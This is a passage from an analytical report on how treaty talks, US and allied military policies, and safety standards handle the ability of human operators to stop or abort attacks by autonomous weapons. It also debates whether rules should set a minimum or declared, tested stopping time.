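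Türkiye, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, went further on legal force. It said that even the paragraphs worded with "must" apply to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations, and that by accepting them it wasn't acknowledging that they reflect settled customary law. The judges in the Kupreškić case had relied on the apparent lack of objections to Article 57. Türkiye's statement didn't reject that article, but it makes the September text weaker evidence of a customary duty.

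The chair then stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially staying on the same day. This is probably why the official adoption date is 4 September, although Human Rights Watch reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The report set out elements for a possible instrument. Before its adoption, France reminded the other delegations that the text wasn't a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. The parties to the CCW then met in November at the Seventh Review Conference to decide how to continue.

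At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the agreed elements. Russia agreed that human control matters for complying with the law, but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" of control to states. Under that approach, each government would decide whether its weapons need an abort function and how quickly that function has to work.

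Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. That was a majority of the 128 parties the chair reported, but it wasn't enough because the CCW decides by consensus.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), a group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and will make recommendations on its legal nature. The instrument could be a binding protocol, but the mandate doesn't require that. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as the opponents of binding rules. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

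Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The month before, 163 states had called for such a mandate in a UN General Assembly committee resolution. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, criticised the agreed mandate as "watered-down".

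The mandate gives delegations time to replace "timely" with something more precise and to decide whether automatic self-destruction can substitute for a human decision to stop an attack. If they agree on a binding protocol, it will apply only to the states that join it.

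## What do military standards and policies require?

Armed forces already buy and use autonomous weapons under their own rules, while diplomats have two years to work out what "timely" deactivation should mean. The most detailed public example of these military rules is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It binds the whole department, from the people who design a weapon to the commanders who use it.

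The directive lists what designers have to build in and which weapons need approval from senior officials. It doesn't ban any weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, said when the department released the new version, according to Breaking Defense. It excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand. CAPTOR would therefore fall outside it, and an FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target over a fibre-optic cable probably would too.

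### How soon is soon enough?

The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as an autonomous weapon whose operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is the closest it comes to setting the length of an abort window, and it defines the limit by damage rather than in seconds. That makes some sense because the directive covers both a ship's gun and a munition that circles for half an hour, and ten seconds could be far too long for the gun and needlessly short for the munition.

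"Unacceptable levels" is open to interpretation, though. In the earlier example, switching off the battery saves only four of the six friendly aircraft it selected. A designer could argue that the operator stopped the attack before the damage became unacceptable, but others could argue that losing two friendly aircraft was already unacceptable. The glossary defines collateral damage as unintended when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so the commander seems to set the level. But engineers have to choose the length of the veto window years before that commander takes over.

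The definition also concerns what designers intended operators to be able to do, so a battery with a ten-second veto meets it on paper even if most crews need 15 seconds to spot a wrong label. The directive requires a display that trained operators can readily understand, that gives feedback on the system's status and that makes clear which actions the system will take by itself. It also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are useful, but they wouldn't necessarily have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew could read the label on their screen but the label was wrong.

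The directive doesn't require supervision. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes supervised weapons but isn't limited to them, so the department can field a weapon that no operator can stop after activation if it passes the senior review and meets the other design rules.

### Limits that the weapon enforces

One of those rules requires a weapon, whether or not anyone is watching, to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before it continues. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the directive, points out that the 2012 version limited only time. He led the group that drafted that version and concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons with no bounds in time and geography.

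This sets a maximum length for the attack but doesn't guarantee a minimum time for stopping it. Suppose a commander gives a loitering munition 20 minutes to search a square five kilometres wide (illustrative figures). If it finds nothing in that time, it has to request instructions or stop, and if it has lost its link, it has to stop. But if it selects a bus inside the square after 12 minutes, it is within both limits and can dive at once, without giving anyone time to object.

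Scharre also noticed that the wording had become softer. In the old directive, testing and training were meant to "ensure" that weapons behaved as intended, whereas in the new one they are meant to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The new wording is more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient. In the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It expressly doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

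### When communications fail

Under the 2012 directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost contact, it wasn't allowed to select and attack targets that an authorised person hadn't already selected. The 2023 version has no such rule.

The change matters less than it might seem. By definition, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link drops therefore has an autonomous mode, and the new directive requires senior review of any weapon with such a mode unless an exemption applies. The decision on a design that the old directive banned now rests mostly with the reviewers. Neither version prohibits a drone of the kind used in Ukraine from flying on to the vehicle its pilot had locked, even if nobody could call it off.

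For operator-supervised weapons, the 2023 text requires that operators be able to end engagements even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. Taken literally, this means that a weapon isn't operator-supervised if its only stop command travels over a radio link that an enemy can jam. Because the glossary names jamming, a project team should at least have to explain how operators would stop the weapon while an enemy is jamming it, even if the drafters didn't expect any system to survive every failure.

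### Which weapons skip the senior review?

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the department fields them. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon keeps to its limits and has clear procedures for deactivation. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle. They may target only equipment.
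- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which can include some electronic attacks.

Patriot and Aegis, in their usual defensive role, fit the second group. The exemption therefore covers weapons with some of the shortest abort windows, including Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. These weapons are presumably exempt because a base under missile attack can't do without them and a person is watching. They must still meet the directive's design rules and go through the ordinary process for buying and testing weapons.

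But this makes "operator-supervised" a convenient label for anyone who wants to avoid the senior review. The 2023 directive requires a written record of why a weapon is exempt, which Scharre compares to adding a box to tick, so that no weapon skips the review without anyone noticing. It doesn't require the project to show how many seconds its operators have or need.

The exemption has also widened. Under the 2012 rules, Scharre explains, an exempt weapon had to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The department can now use one as part of a network with nobody beside it, or put a weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Being close to a weapon wouldn't help much with a single attack, because a soldier would need about 15 seconds to run 60 metres to the launcher. It could help a great deal with a system that keeps firing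 and doesn't respond to commands, because a person nearby could cut the power without a communications link.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012 all three reviewers had to request the waiver, but now any one of the senior officials involved can. A weapon that gets a waiver must still be designed to keep to its limits, but it skips the review in which senior officials would have checked that it was.

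### The overdue update

The 2023 directive is probably still in force, although an update was due by 3 September 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language article that relays reporting by the Washington Post, and no announcement seems to have followed by early December. The Pentagon may still have updated the directive without telling the public, as it did when it revised its targeting doctrine in April.

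Under the memorandum, the new directive has to be consistent with a policy that military AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Both an abort command sent three seconds before impact and a software patch issued three weeks after the weapon hit the wrong building would meet that definition. Unless the new directive keeps the older wording about unacceptable damage, it could set a weaker time standard than the directive it replaces.

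The memorandum requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. A weapon can still have an abort function, but only if the military alone controls it. For example, a manufacturer couldn't keep a remote off switch for the drones it makes. Strategic Air Command had a similar worry about destruct codes for nuclear missiles.

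The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so part of the new policy may never become public. It gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing military AI. A test of how long operators need to stop a weapon would fit well among those methods, but the memorandum doesn't require one.

Outside the government, the argument has been mostly about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a complete rewrite. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. If the Pentagon agreed, the duty to provide clear deactivation procedures would apply to that software as well as to the drone or missile that carries out the attack. An operator could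 then stop a bad list of targets before it reached multiple launchers.

### The "governable" principle

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for all its AI, including weapons. The last, "governable", requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The draft by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, referred to "human or automated" disengagement. The final version doesn't specify who or what must stop the system, so an onboard monitor that shuts the weapon down might satisfy the requirement.

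NATO adopted nearly the same principle, which it calls "governability", in its AI strategy of October 2021. The principle includes appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour. The strategy is a political commitment among allies, and each must turn it into national rules.

The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The February 2023 version similarly said that states should design military AI so that they can disengage or deactivate it. By November, deactivation had become one example of how a state might respond to unintended behaviour, so a state that preferred another safeguard could still endorse the declaration in good faith.

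All three texts depend on the phrase "unintended behaviour", which covers a drone that veers off course or a program that starts attacking tractors. The phrase less clearly covers the train at Grdelica. An autonomous weapon flying towards that bridge could have been behaving exactly as its designers intended when the circumstances changed. The same could happen if a bus stopped beside a tank that the weapon was attacking. The legal duty to cancel an attack applies in these cases, but a stop function designed only for malfunctions might not cover them.

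The United Kingdom's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context. It does not require real-time human supervision of every attack, because a ship attacked by hypersonic missiles, for example, may have to open fire faster than a person can react. JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, sets out procedures for applying the policy. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires higher-level approval for riskier projects. The UK uses this process to decide how much human control each weapon needs, so the required level can differ between weapons.

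A principle affects a weapon only if the project team writes it into the requirements. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten officials said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's "Responsible AI" tenets, guidelines that grew out of the 2020 principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

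Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and they included tools for surveillance and decision support as well as for finding targets. The audit also wasn't about stop functions. Still, a system that nobody monitors can't meet the governable principle in practice, because someone has to notice unintended behaviour before they can deactivate the system. The tenets come from a memo, which the director of the review stressed isn't an instruction. The five principles have a firmer basis for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with them.

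### From hazard to requirement

The directive refers engineers to MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 standard for system safety. The standard gives a method for ranking hazards and choosing safeguards, but it doesn't require an abort function. Contractors have to follow it when their contract says so.

Suppose a munition flies for 30 minutes to a target chosen before launch, and on one flight in 200 a civilian vehicle stops beside the target before the munition arrives. (The weapon's figures here are illustrative.) Engineers first rate how bad the result could be, and a death puts it in the worst of four categories, "catastrophic". They then estimate how likely it is over the weapon's life. In the example scale in the standard's appendix, a chance between one in 100 and one in 1,000 is "occasional", between one in 1,000 and one in a million is "remote", and anything rarer is "improbable".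 A matrix combines the two ratings into a level of risk.

| Share of these attacks that operators stop | Chance of hitting the vehicle, per munition | Likelihood | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 200 | Occasional | High |
| 90% | 1 in 2,000 | Remote | Serious |
| 99.9% | 1 in 200,000 | Remote | Serious |
| 99.99% | 1 in 2 million | Improbable | Medium |

The weapons in the two middle rows have the same rating, although one is 100 times safer than the other. The standard requires engineers to reduce risk as far as cost, schedule and performance reasonably allow, but a team that cares mainly about the rating has little reason to improve on 90%.

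No human operator could achieve the risk level in the last row. The loitering munition in the earlier example had a blind end of 9.9 seconds, which is 0.55% of a 30-minute flight. If the vehicle is equally likely to arrive at any moment during the flight, at least 0.55% of arrivals come too late for anyone to respond, even with a perfect link and an operator who never looks away. To reduce the risk to "improbable", the blind end would have to be shorter than 0.36 seconds.

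In its order of preference for safeguards, the standard puts removing the hazard first, then changing the design to reduce it, then adding safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. An abort function is partly a safety device, but it works only if an operator follows a procedure, so it depends on the least preferred kind of safeguard. Using a smaller warhead ranks higher, as does choosing targets well away from roads. An engineer who follows the standard should treat the abort function as protection against the danger that remains after those changes.

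The standard also classifies software partly by whether it leaves time to intervene. Its top category, confusingly called "autonomous", covers software that can cause an accident without leaving any possibility of detecting the problem and intervening. The category below it covers software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, but the standard sets no minimum for that time. For a hazard that could kill, both categories require the strictest level of checking, including analysis of the code itself. The requirements ease only when the software can't complete the dangerous action until a person or another system gives a command, which is roughly what having a human in the loop means.

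The Pentagon's safety guide for unmanned systems, published in 2007 and since revised, includes a precept calling for authorised people or systems to be able to abort operations and return the unmanned system to a safe state, "if possible". Another precept requires a system that unexpectedly loses its command link to switch to a predetermined and expected state. This doesn't prohibit the system from continuing an attack, as long as the designers decided on this in advance and the operators know about it.

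IEEE 7009, a voluntary standard published in 2024 by the engineering association IEEE, covers fail-safe design for autonomous machines of all kinds. It includes procedures for measuring how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. A factory robot can usually fail safely by stopping, but the designers of a weapon would first have to decide what "safe" means in flight.

### What a specification could look like

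Put together, these documents would let a force write a requirement with a number in it. For the munition above, it might say that the crew and the weapon together must prevent the strike in at least 95% of trials in which a vehicle arrives ten seconds or more before impact. Engineers would then divide up the ten seconds:

| Part of the system | Time allowed | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
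| Picture reaches the operator | 0.2 s | Measure the delay under realistic interference |
| Operator notices and decides | 7 s | Run simulated attacks with trained crews |
| Command reaches the weapon | 0.2 s | Measure the delay under realistic interference |
| Weapon turns away by 20 metres | 2 s | Flight tests at different speeds and angles |
| Margin | 0.6 s | |

The operator's seven seconds are the largest share of the time and the hardest to verify. If crews pass 59 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 95%. Demonstrating a 99.9% rate with the same confidence would take 2,995 flawless trials. Crews must not know when a mistake is coming, so testers have to hide the mistakes among routine attacks. If one in every 20 simulated attacks contains a mistake, 59 trials require 1,180 attacks. Testers also need many different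 crews, because 59 successes by one excellent operator are weak evidence about everyone else.

After that, any change to the weapon can undo the result. The directive requires new tests after changes to check that critical safety features still work. If an update delays the video by another two seconds, the operator has five seconds left instead of seven, even though nobody has touched the abort function. Reviewers could easily miss this. The September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, as ExecutiveGov describes it, stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk". That saves time when nothing important has changed, but someone has to recognise that two seconds of extra delay is important.

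### Do the texts require the ability but not its duration?

Critics often complain that rules like these require a way to stop a weapon without specifying how long that option must remain available. The table compares the main texts on this point.

| Document | Binding? | What must be stoppable | Wording on time | Number of seconds | Rule for a lost link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, within the department | Engagements by operator-supervised weapons; any covered weapon must stop or ask at its set limits | Before unacceptable damage | None | None specific, but jamming counts as a failure |
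| US "governable" principle (2020) | Yes for weapons, through the directive | AI systems that show unintended behaviour | None | None | None |
| NATO AI strategy (2021) | Political commitment | The same, with deactivation as one possible step | None | None | None |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | The same, with deactivation as an example | None | None | None |
| UK policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, within the ministry | Depends on the human involvement that suits the context | Depends on the context | None | Left to each project |
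| MIL-STD-882E (2012) | When a contract requires it | No particular function | Whether software leaves time to intervene | None | Engineers analyse it as a hazard |
| Unmanned-systems safety precepts (2007) | No, guidance | Operations, if possible | None | None | Switch to a predetermined state |
| IEEE 7009 (2024) | No, voluntary | The system has to fail safely | Left to the designer | None | Left to the designer |

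None of the documents sets a minimum abort window in seconds. The US directive allows weapons that no operator can stop, MIL-STD-882E doesn't require a stop function, and the Political Declaration only suggests one.

The directive's definition of a supervised weapon does limit how long stopping an attack can take. A weapon that can be stopped only after it has done unacceptable damage fails the definition, however well its off switch works. For some weapons, this limit is stricter than a fixed number of seconds. However, nobody has to show in advance that a trained crew can meet it.

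The Pentagon could fix that without rewriting the directive. The 2023 version already requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, as well as "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts that don't use AI. Those thresholds and requirements could cover a stop button, its radio link and the time a crew has to use them.

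## Should rules set a minimum time to stop a weapon?

A law could set the minimum number of seconds that the military texts leave out. In 2026, ARI, the advocacy group that blames the Tornado shootdown partly on a lack of time, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement that follows.

This minimum would be the default for attacks on people and on "platforms" such as vehicles, ships and aircraft. Commanders could waive it when they had to act faster, and the armed services could require more time where there are many civilians or the type of target is easy to misidentify. The rule would exclude defences against incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which protects tanks from rockets. ARI argues that physics determines how much time these systems have.

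The exclusion makes sense for a tank with a third of a second to react, but a rule that exempts every defence against incoming munitions would depend on the system identifying its target correctly. The crews that fired at the Tornado and at the F/A-18s in 2003 and 2024 all believed they were facing missiles. Under such a rule, that belief could have exempted all of these attacks from the delay meant to catch the mistake. It would be safer to exempt named short-range systems, however the target is classified.

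ARI's rule, as worded, would count the five seconds even when nobody is watching. A loitering munition with no link to an operator could comply by circling for five seconds before it dives. One recommendation might also cover 12 targets, which would leave the operator 0.4 seconds for each.

### Do the studies support five seconds?

ARI's number, five seconds, is halfway between its two figures from driving research, which are three seconds for minimal awareness and seven seconds for the point after which understanding improves little. It is also well below ten seconds, and ARI argues that waiting longer than that can have real disadvantages.

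The two lower figures probably come from a study by Lu and colleagues that showed people clips of traffic. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, so nobody in the experiment watched for five. In a pilot study beforehand, seven people pressed a key when they felt they had seen enough to take over safely. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and the fastest response took three. A minimum time for ordinary operators shouldn't be based on the fastest of seven people.

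Lu and colleagues also summarise other driving experiments, whose results differ. Mok and colleagues found that few drivers got safely past a hazard with two seconds' warning, but that drivers did considerably better with five or eight. This is probably the best support for a five-second minimum. But Samuel and colleagues found that drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. A wrong label on a radar screen is more like the hidden pedestrian, because nothing draws the operator's attention to it. In a later paper, Lu, Happee and de Winter report that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds. This research could therefore also justify a minimum of seven or eight seconds.

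The ten-second ceiling has weaker support. It probably comes from *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), in which 24 people played an infantry soldier in a simulation. The players carried a display showing where friendly soldiers were. When the display ran ten seconds behind, they shot friendly soldiers more often, even if they knew about the lag, and hit enemies about as often as before.

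Bryant and Smith tested the effect of old information and didn't make anyone wait ten seconds before firing, so their result doesn't show that a long pause is harmful. It does suggest that a rule setting a minimum time to stop a weapon should also limit how old the operator's information may be, because five seconds spent studying information that is ten seconds out of date could make a wrong attack more likely.

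Five seconds is therefore a compromise between two rough figures. ARI presents it as a minimum and accepts that it might not have prevented the Tornado shootdown. ARI also argues that the delay would be familiar, because Patriot and Aegis already give supervisors a window in the "low single-digit seconds". If that is right, some of those windows are shorter than five seconds, and the rule would have to lengthen or exempt them.

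### Five more seconds with the same screen

ARI illustrates the problem with an imagined naval intelligence officer. Her system reports, with 94% confidence, that an armed boat is closing on her carrier group. She has time to read the number before she approves the strike, but not to check whether the radio signal came from the boat in the satellite image, or whether the system's training data included that type of hull from that angle.

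In five seconds, she might answer the question about the signal if the display showed both positions and the time of each. She couldn't answer the question about training data, which engineers would have to settle before the ship sailed. If the screen showed only a symbol and "94%", she would know no more after five seconds than after one.

Suppose, for illustration, that 94 of every 100 recommended attacks are right and nothing on an operator's screen distinguishes them from the six wrong ones. If she vetoes ten at random, she will stop 0.6 wrong attacks and 9.4 right ones on average, and 94% of the remaining attacks will still be right. Now suppose that a second sensor reports after four seconds and flags five of the six wrong recommendations and nine of the right ones. If she vetoes everything flagged, 85 right attacks and one wrong one go ahead, so almost 99% are right. A three-second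 pause would not help, because it would end before the second sensor reported.

A delay can help without new information if the operator is still reading the information already available. Otherwise, it makes more sense for the delay to last until new information arrives, such as the next radar update or the reply to a second identification query, than for a fixed number of seconds.

The order of information may matter too. Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that when a machine gives its recommendation first, it influences all the thinking that follows. ARI's five seconds start with the recommendation. A display could instead show the object for a few seconds before labelling it. That might not be enough, since most participants in Holbrook and colleagues' simulation formed their own view first but still gave it up when a robot disagreed.

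### Judgement before activation

For Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, the debate concentrates on the wrong part of the process. He is a US Army strategist, and he wrote this monograph for the Army War College. In his view, people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and choose when and where to use them. Policy therefore shouldn't fixate on what an operator can do after activation. It should define human judgement across the whole engagement, and he proposes four parts:

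- Certification. The people who plan for or use these weapons would train on them and earn a formal qualification, partly through simulated missions.
- Authority. Policy would state which commanders may release which weapons. A division might control those that fly deep into enemy territory, and a battalion might control less controversial ones.
- Restrictions. Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas, types of target and how long a weapon may operate without human contact.
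- Accountability. Units would report and investigate unintended attacks, perhaps through a database like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents.

If a certified staff planned a lawful attack in this way, Deveraux would consider the requirement for appropriate human judgement met, even if no one could stop the weapon afterwards.

Deveraux, like ARI, doubts that people can meaningfully override fast defensive systems, because of automation bias and the speed required. But ARI concludes that operators need more time, while Deveraux concludes that the decisions before activation matter most. The Tornado case gives both conclusions some support, because the Army made its worst mistakes before the crew saw the aircraft, but the crew could probably still have avoided the shootdown by waiting.

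Deveraux also wants to redefine the "loop" so that no weapon can be outside human control. This makes the idea of control less useful, because a reckless launch and a careful one would both count as controlled. His four requirements would have to distinguish between them, but a busy staff can complete a checklist without much thought.

Deveraux's own examples include a way to stop the weapon. In one, a swarm of small drones protects troops from enemy drones, and an operator with a tablet can redirect the swarm or end its mission. The commander may relieve the operator of that task if the unit is in danger of being overrun. In another, loitering munitions form an airborne minefield that a commander can switch off to let neutral traffic pass. Deveraux evidently values the ability to stop a weapon, but he wouldn't make it a condition of using one.

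Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, opposes new restrictions more strongly. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that treaties would restrain only the countries that obey them. He also expects faster attacks to end wars sooner and reduce casualties on both sides, but he offers no comparison of casualties as evidence. But he says uncrewed aircraft can usually stay over a target longer than crewed ones, so they can take "all the time necessary" before using force. This point favours waiting, because a five-second minimum would make almost no difference to such an aircraft.

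### Limits set beforehand

Wood makes the most detailed case for control without a stop button. He compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat, which its owner controls by setting the temperature, without approving each change in the heating. A commander can similarly control a weapon by choosing its sensors, its targets, and the time and place of the attack.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The approach works only if the commander understands the weapon's weaknesses. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

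| Control | What it can prevent | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on target type | Attacks on cars and buses | A bulldozer that looks like a tank, or a bus parked beside a real one |
| Limit on area | Attacks in a nearby town | A family that drives into the area |
| Limit on duration | Attacks long after the plan has gone out of date | A change in the first few minutes |
| Limit on the number of attacks | A long series of wrong attacks | The first wrong attack |
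| Stopping | Harm from events that nobody foresaw | Anything the operator doesn't notice, or notices too late, and any attack after the link fails |

Limits keep working when an enemy jams the link, and planners may have hours to think about them. But the planners have to anticipate the problem. Deveraux suggests that munitions watching a supply route might attack when three or more vehicles are present. An aid convoy would meet that condition. At Djakovica in 1999, the length of the column made somebody doubt the target, but the column would have been a valid target under a rule that only counted vehicles.

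Some limits also reduce sound attacks by the same proportion as mistakes. Suppose Wood's anti-tank weapon attacks a bulldozer on one mission in 100. Halving both the search area and the search time cuts this to about one in 400, but the weapon also finds only about a quarter as many tanks. Searching at night works better if only a tenth of the bulldozers but half of the tanks are out then, because mistakes fall to one mission in 1,000 and the force keeps half of its sound attacks.

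An operator who stops 80% of the wrong attacks cuts the original rate to one in 500 without losing any tanks, provided the link works and the operator doesn't stop sound attacks by mistake. Using the weapon at night lowers the rate to one in 5,000 with the same operator, or somewhat worse if the operator also sees less in the dark. All these figures are illustrative.

A cap on the number of attacks can also give a person a chance to stop a weapon. If someone had to reapprove a group of munitions after every three attacks, a faulty target description could cause at most three wrong strikes before a person had a chance to notice.

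### Who is to blame?

Supporters of an abort option often argue that it keeps a person responsible for the attack, because whoever had the power to stop it can answer for letting it continue. Holding that person responsible is fair only if they could realistically have acted.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which blame fell unfairly on operators who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system by making the nearest human absorb the blame.

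The tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown may be an example, because an Army board recommended a reprimand even though he may have had no reason to abort the missile. A five-second rule could create more such cases, since a log showing that five seconds had passed would look like proof that the operator had enough time.

Wood places responsibility on the person who deploys the weapon and sets its limits. This person knows they will soon be unable to stop the weapon, so they have a reason to think the attack through. Someone who approves whatever the machine recommends may have less control, even though they press the button each time. The argument is persuasive when it compares a careful planner with a careless operator, but planners can be careless too, and they may have copied their target list from a machine. Wood also assumes that everyone involved is trying to obey the law.

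Deveraux would have investigators examine the whole mission, including the planning and the choice of weapon, which would make the last person in the chain less likely to take all the blame. He adds that an unintended attack doesn't always require the Army to dismiss a commander or an operator.

Investigators could also give other trained crews, say 20 of them, the same screen and the same time to act. If 18 stop the attack, a crew that failed to stop it would need to explain why. If only two stop it, most of the fault probably lies with the designers or with the commander who relied on that crew.

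### Is failing to abort like deciding to attack?

Failing to abort an attack is probably no less serious than launching it when the same person does both, even though many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. An officer who launches a missile, sees a bus pull up beside the target and lets the missile continue is like a driver who sees a pedestrian and doesn't brake. The officer created the danger and could have ended it, so letting the missile continue seems morally very close to launching it with the bus already there.

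The supervisor of an automatic battery hasn't chosen the target, but knows that the missile will launch unless someone cancels it. If he watches the countdown, recognises an airliner and does nothing, he has effectively decided to let the attack happen. If he is looking at another screen, he hasn't decided anything, although he may be negligent. In both cases, the system's log might show a finished countdown and no veto. Requiring approval leaves a clearer record, but the example of ARI's naval officer shows that a recorded approval may also involve little judgement.

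Aborting an attack can also lead to deaths. A slight doubt is enough reason to call off an attack on a parked truck that the force can hit tomorrow, but it may not justify destroying an interceptor that is probably about to save a ship's crew. A person who lets that interceptor continue and turns out to be wrong has made a tragic mistake, but the decision may have been reasonable.

### Declaring and testing a stopping time

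A rule could require the force to declare a stopping time for each system and each use, instead of setting a fixed number. The stopping time would be the shortest time before impact at which a problem can appear and trained crews can still stop the attack in, say, 95% of trials. It would come from tests with real operators, whereas the blind end in the earlier examples was calculated.

The table shows how it might work for one loitering munition, with illustrative figures.

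| Use | Declared stopping time | Time from the machine's choice to impact | What the operator can answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One munition per operator, high dive | 10 s | 30 s | Changes in the first 20 s |
| Four munitions per operator, high dive | 22 s | 30 s | Changes in the first 8 s |
| One munition per operator, low dive | 10 s | 8 s | Nothing reliably |

For the low dive, the force couldn't count the stop button as a safeguard. It would have to get approval before the dive, rely on strict limits, or choose a different weapon.

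The declared time should be long enough for slow crews as well as average ones. EE World describes another driving study, by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no emergency. Suppose that ten weapon crews need 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 14 and 25 seconds to recognise a mistake and send the stop command. The average is 8.9 seconds, but three crews take longer. A declared time of 14 seconds would be long enough for nine of the ten.

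Such a rule would need agreed points at which timing starts and ends, test crews with a normal workload, and testers who don't answer to the manufacturer or the project office. It would also need a lot of simulator time. The earlier example took 1,180 simulated attacks to hide 59 mistakes among routine ones. Testing six combinations of use and workload would take 7,080 attacks, or 236 hours at two minutes each. One simulator running eight hours a day would need about a month, which is as long as Hegseth's strategy allows for putting a newly released AI model into use. After an update, testers could save time by repeating only the trials it might affect.

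Testers could game the result in several ways. A project office could send its best crew, warn operators that a mistake is coming, or use mistakes that are easy to spot. It could start the clock when the operator first looks at the screen, which leaves out the time a busy person takes to notice. A force could also test a munition over open country and then use it in a town.

If a test counted only the wrong attacks that crews failed to stop, crews could get a perfect score by stopping every attack. Testers would therefore also have to count the correct attacks that crews stopped, much as Bryant and Smith counted both the enemies and the friends that their players shot.

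A force might also declare a very long stopping time to protect itself from blame. If it declared 40 seconds, nobody could fault an operator who failed to stop an attack within 30 seconds. A long declared time therefore has to have consequences, such as tighter limits on where the force may use the weapon. Publishing the figure would help outsiders check it, but an enemy could learn from it how slowly the operators react, so governments would probably share it only with cleared inspectors.

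A fixed minimum is easier to enforce because a log shows whether five seconds passed. Rules could combine a short fixed minimum, to prevent instant approvals, with a longer declared time wherever a force relies on people to catch mistakes. States have accepted measured performance standards in a weapons treaty before. The rules on scattered anti-personnel mines set a maximum failure rate and let designers choose the mechanism, although a mine's timer is much easier to test than a person's judgement.
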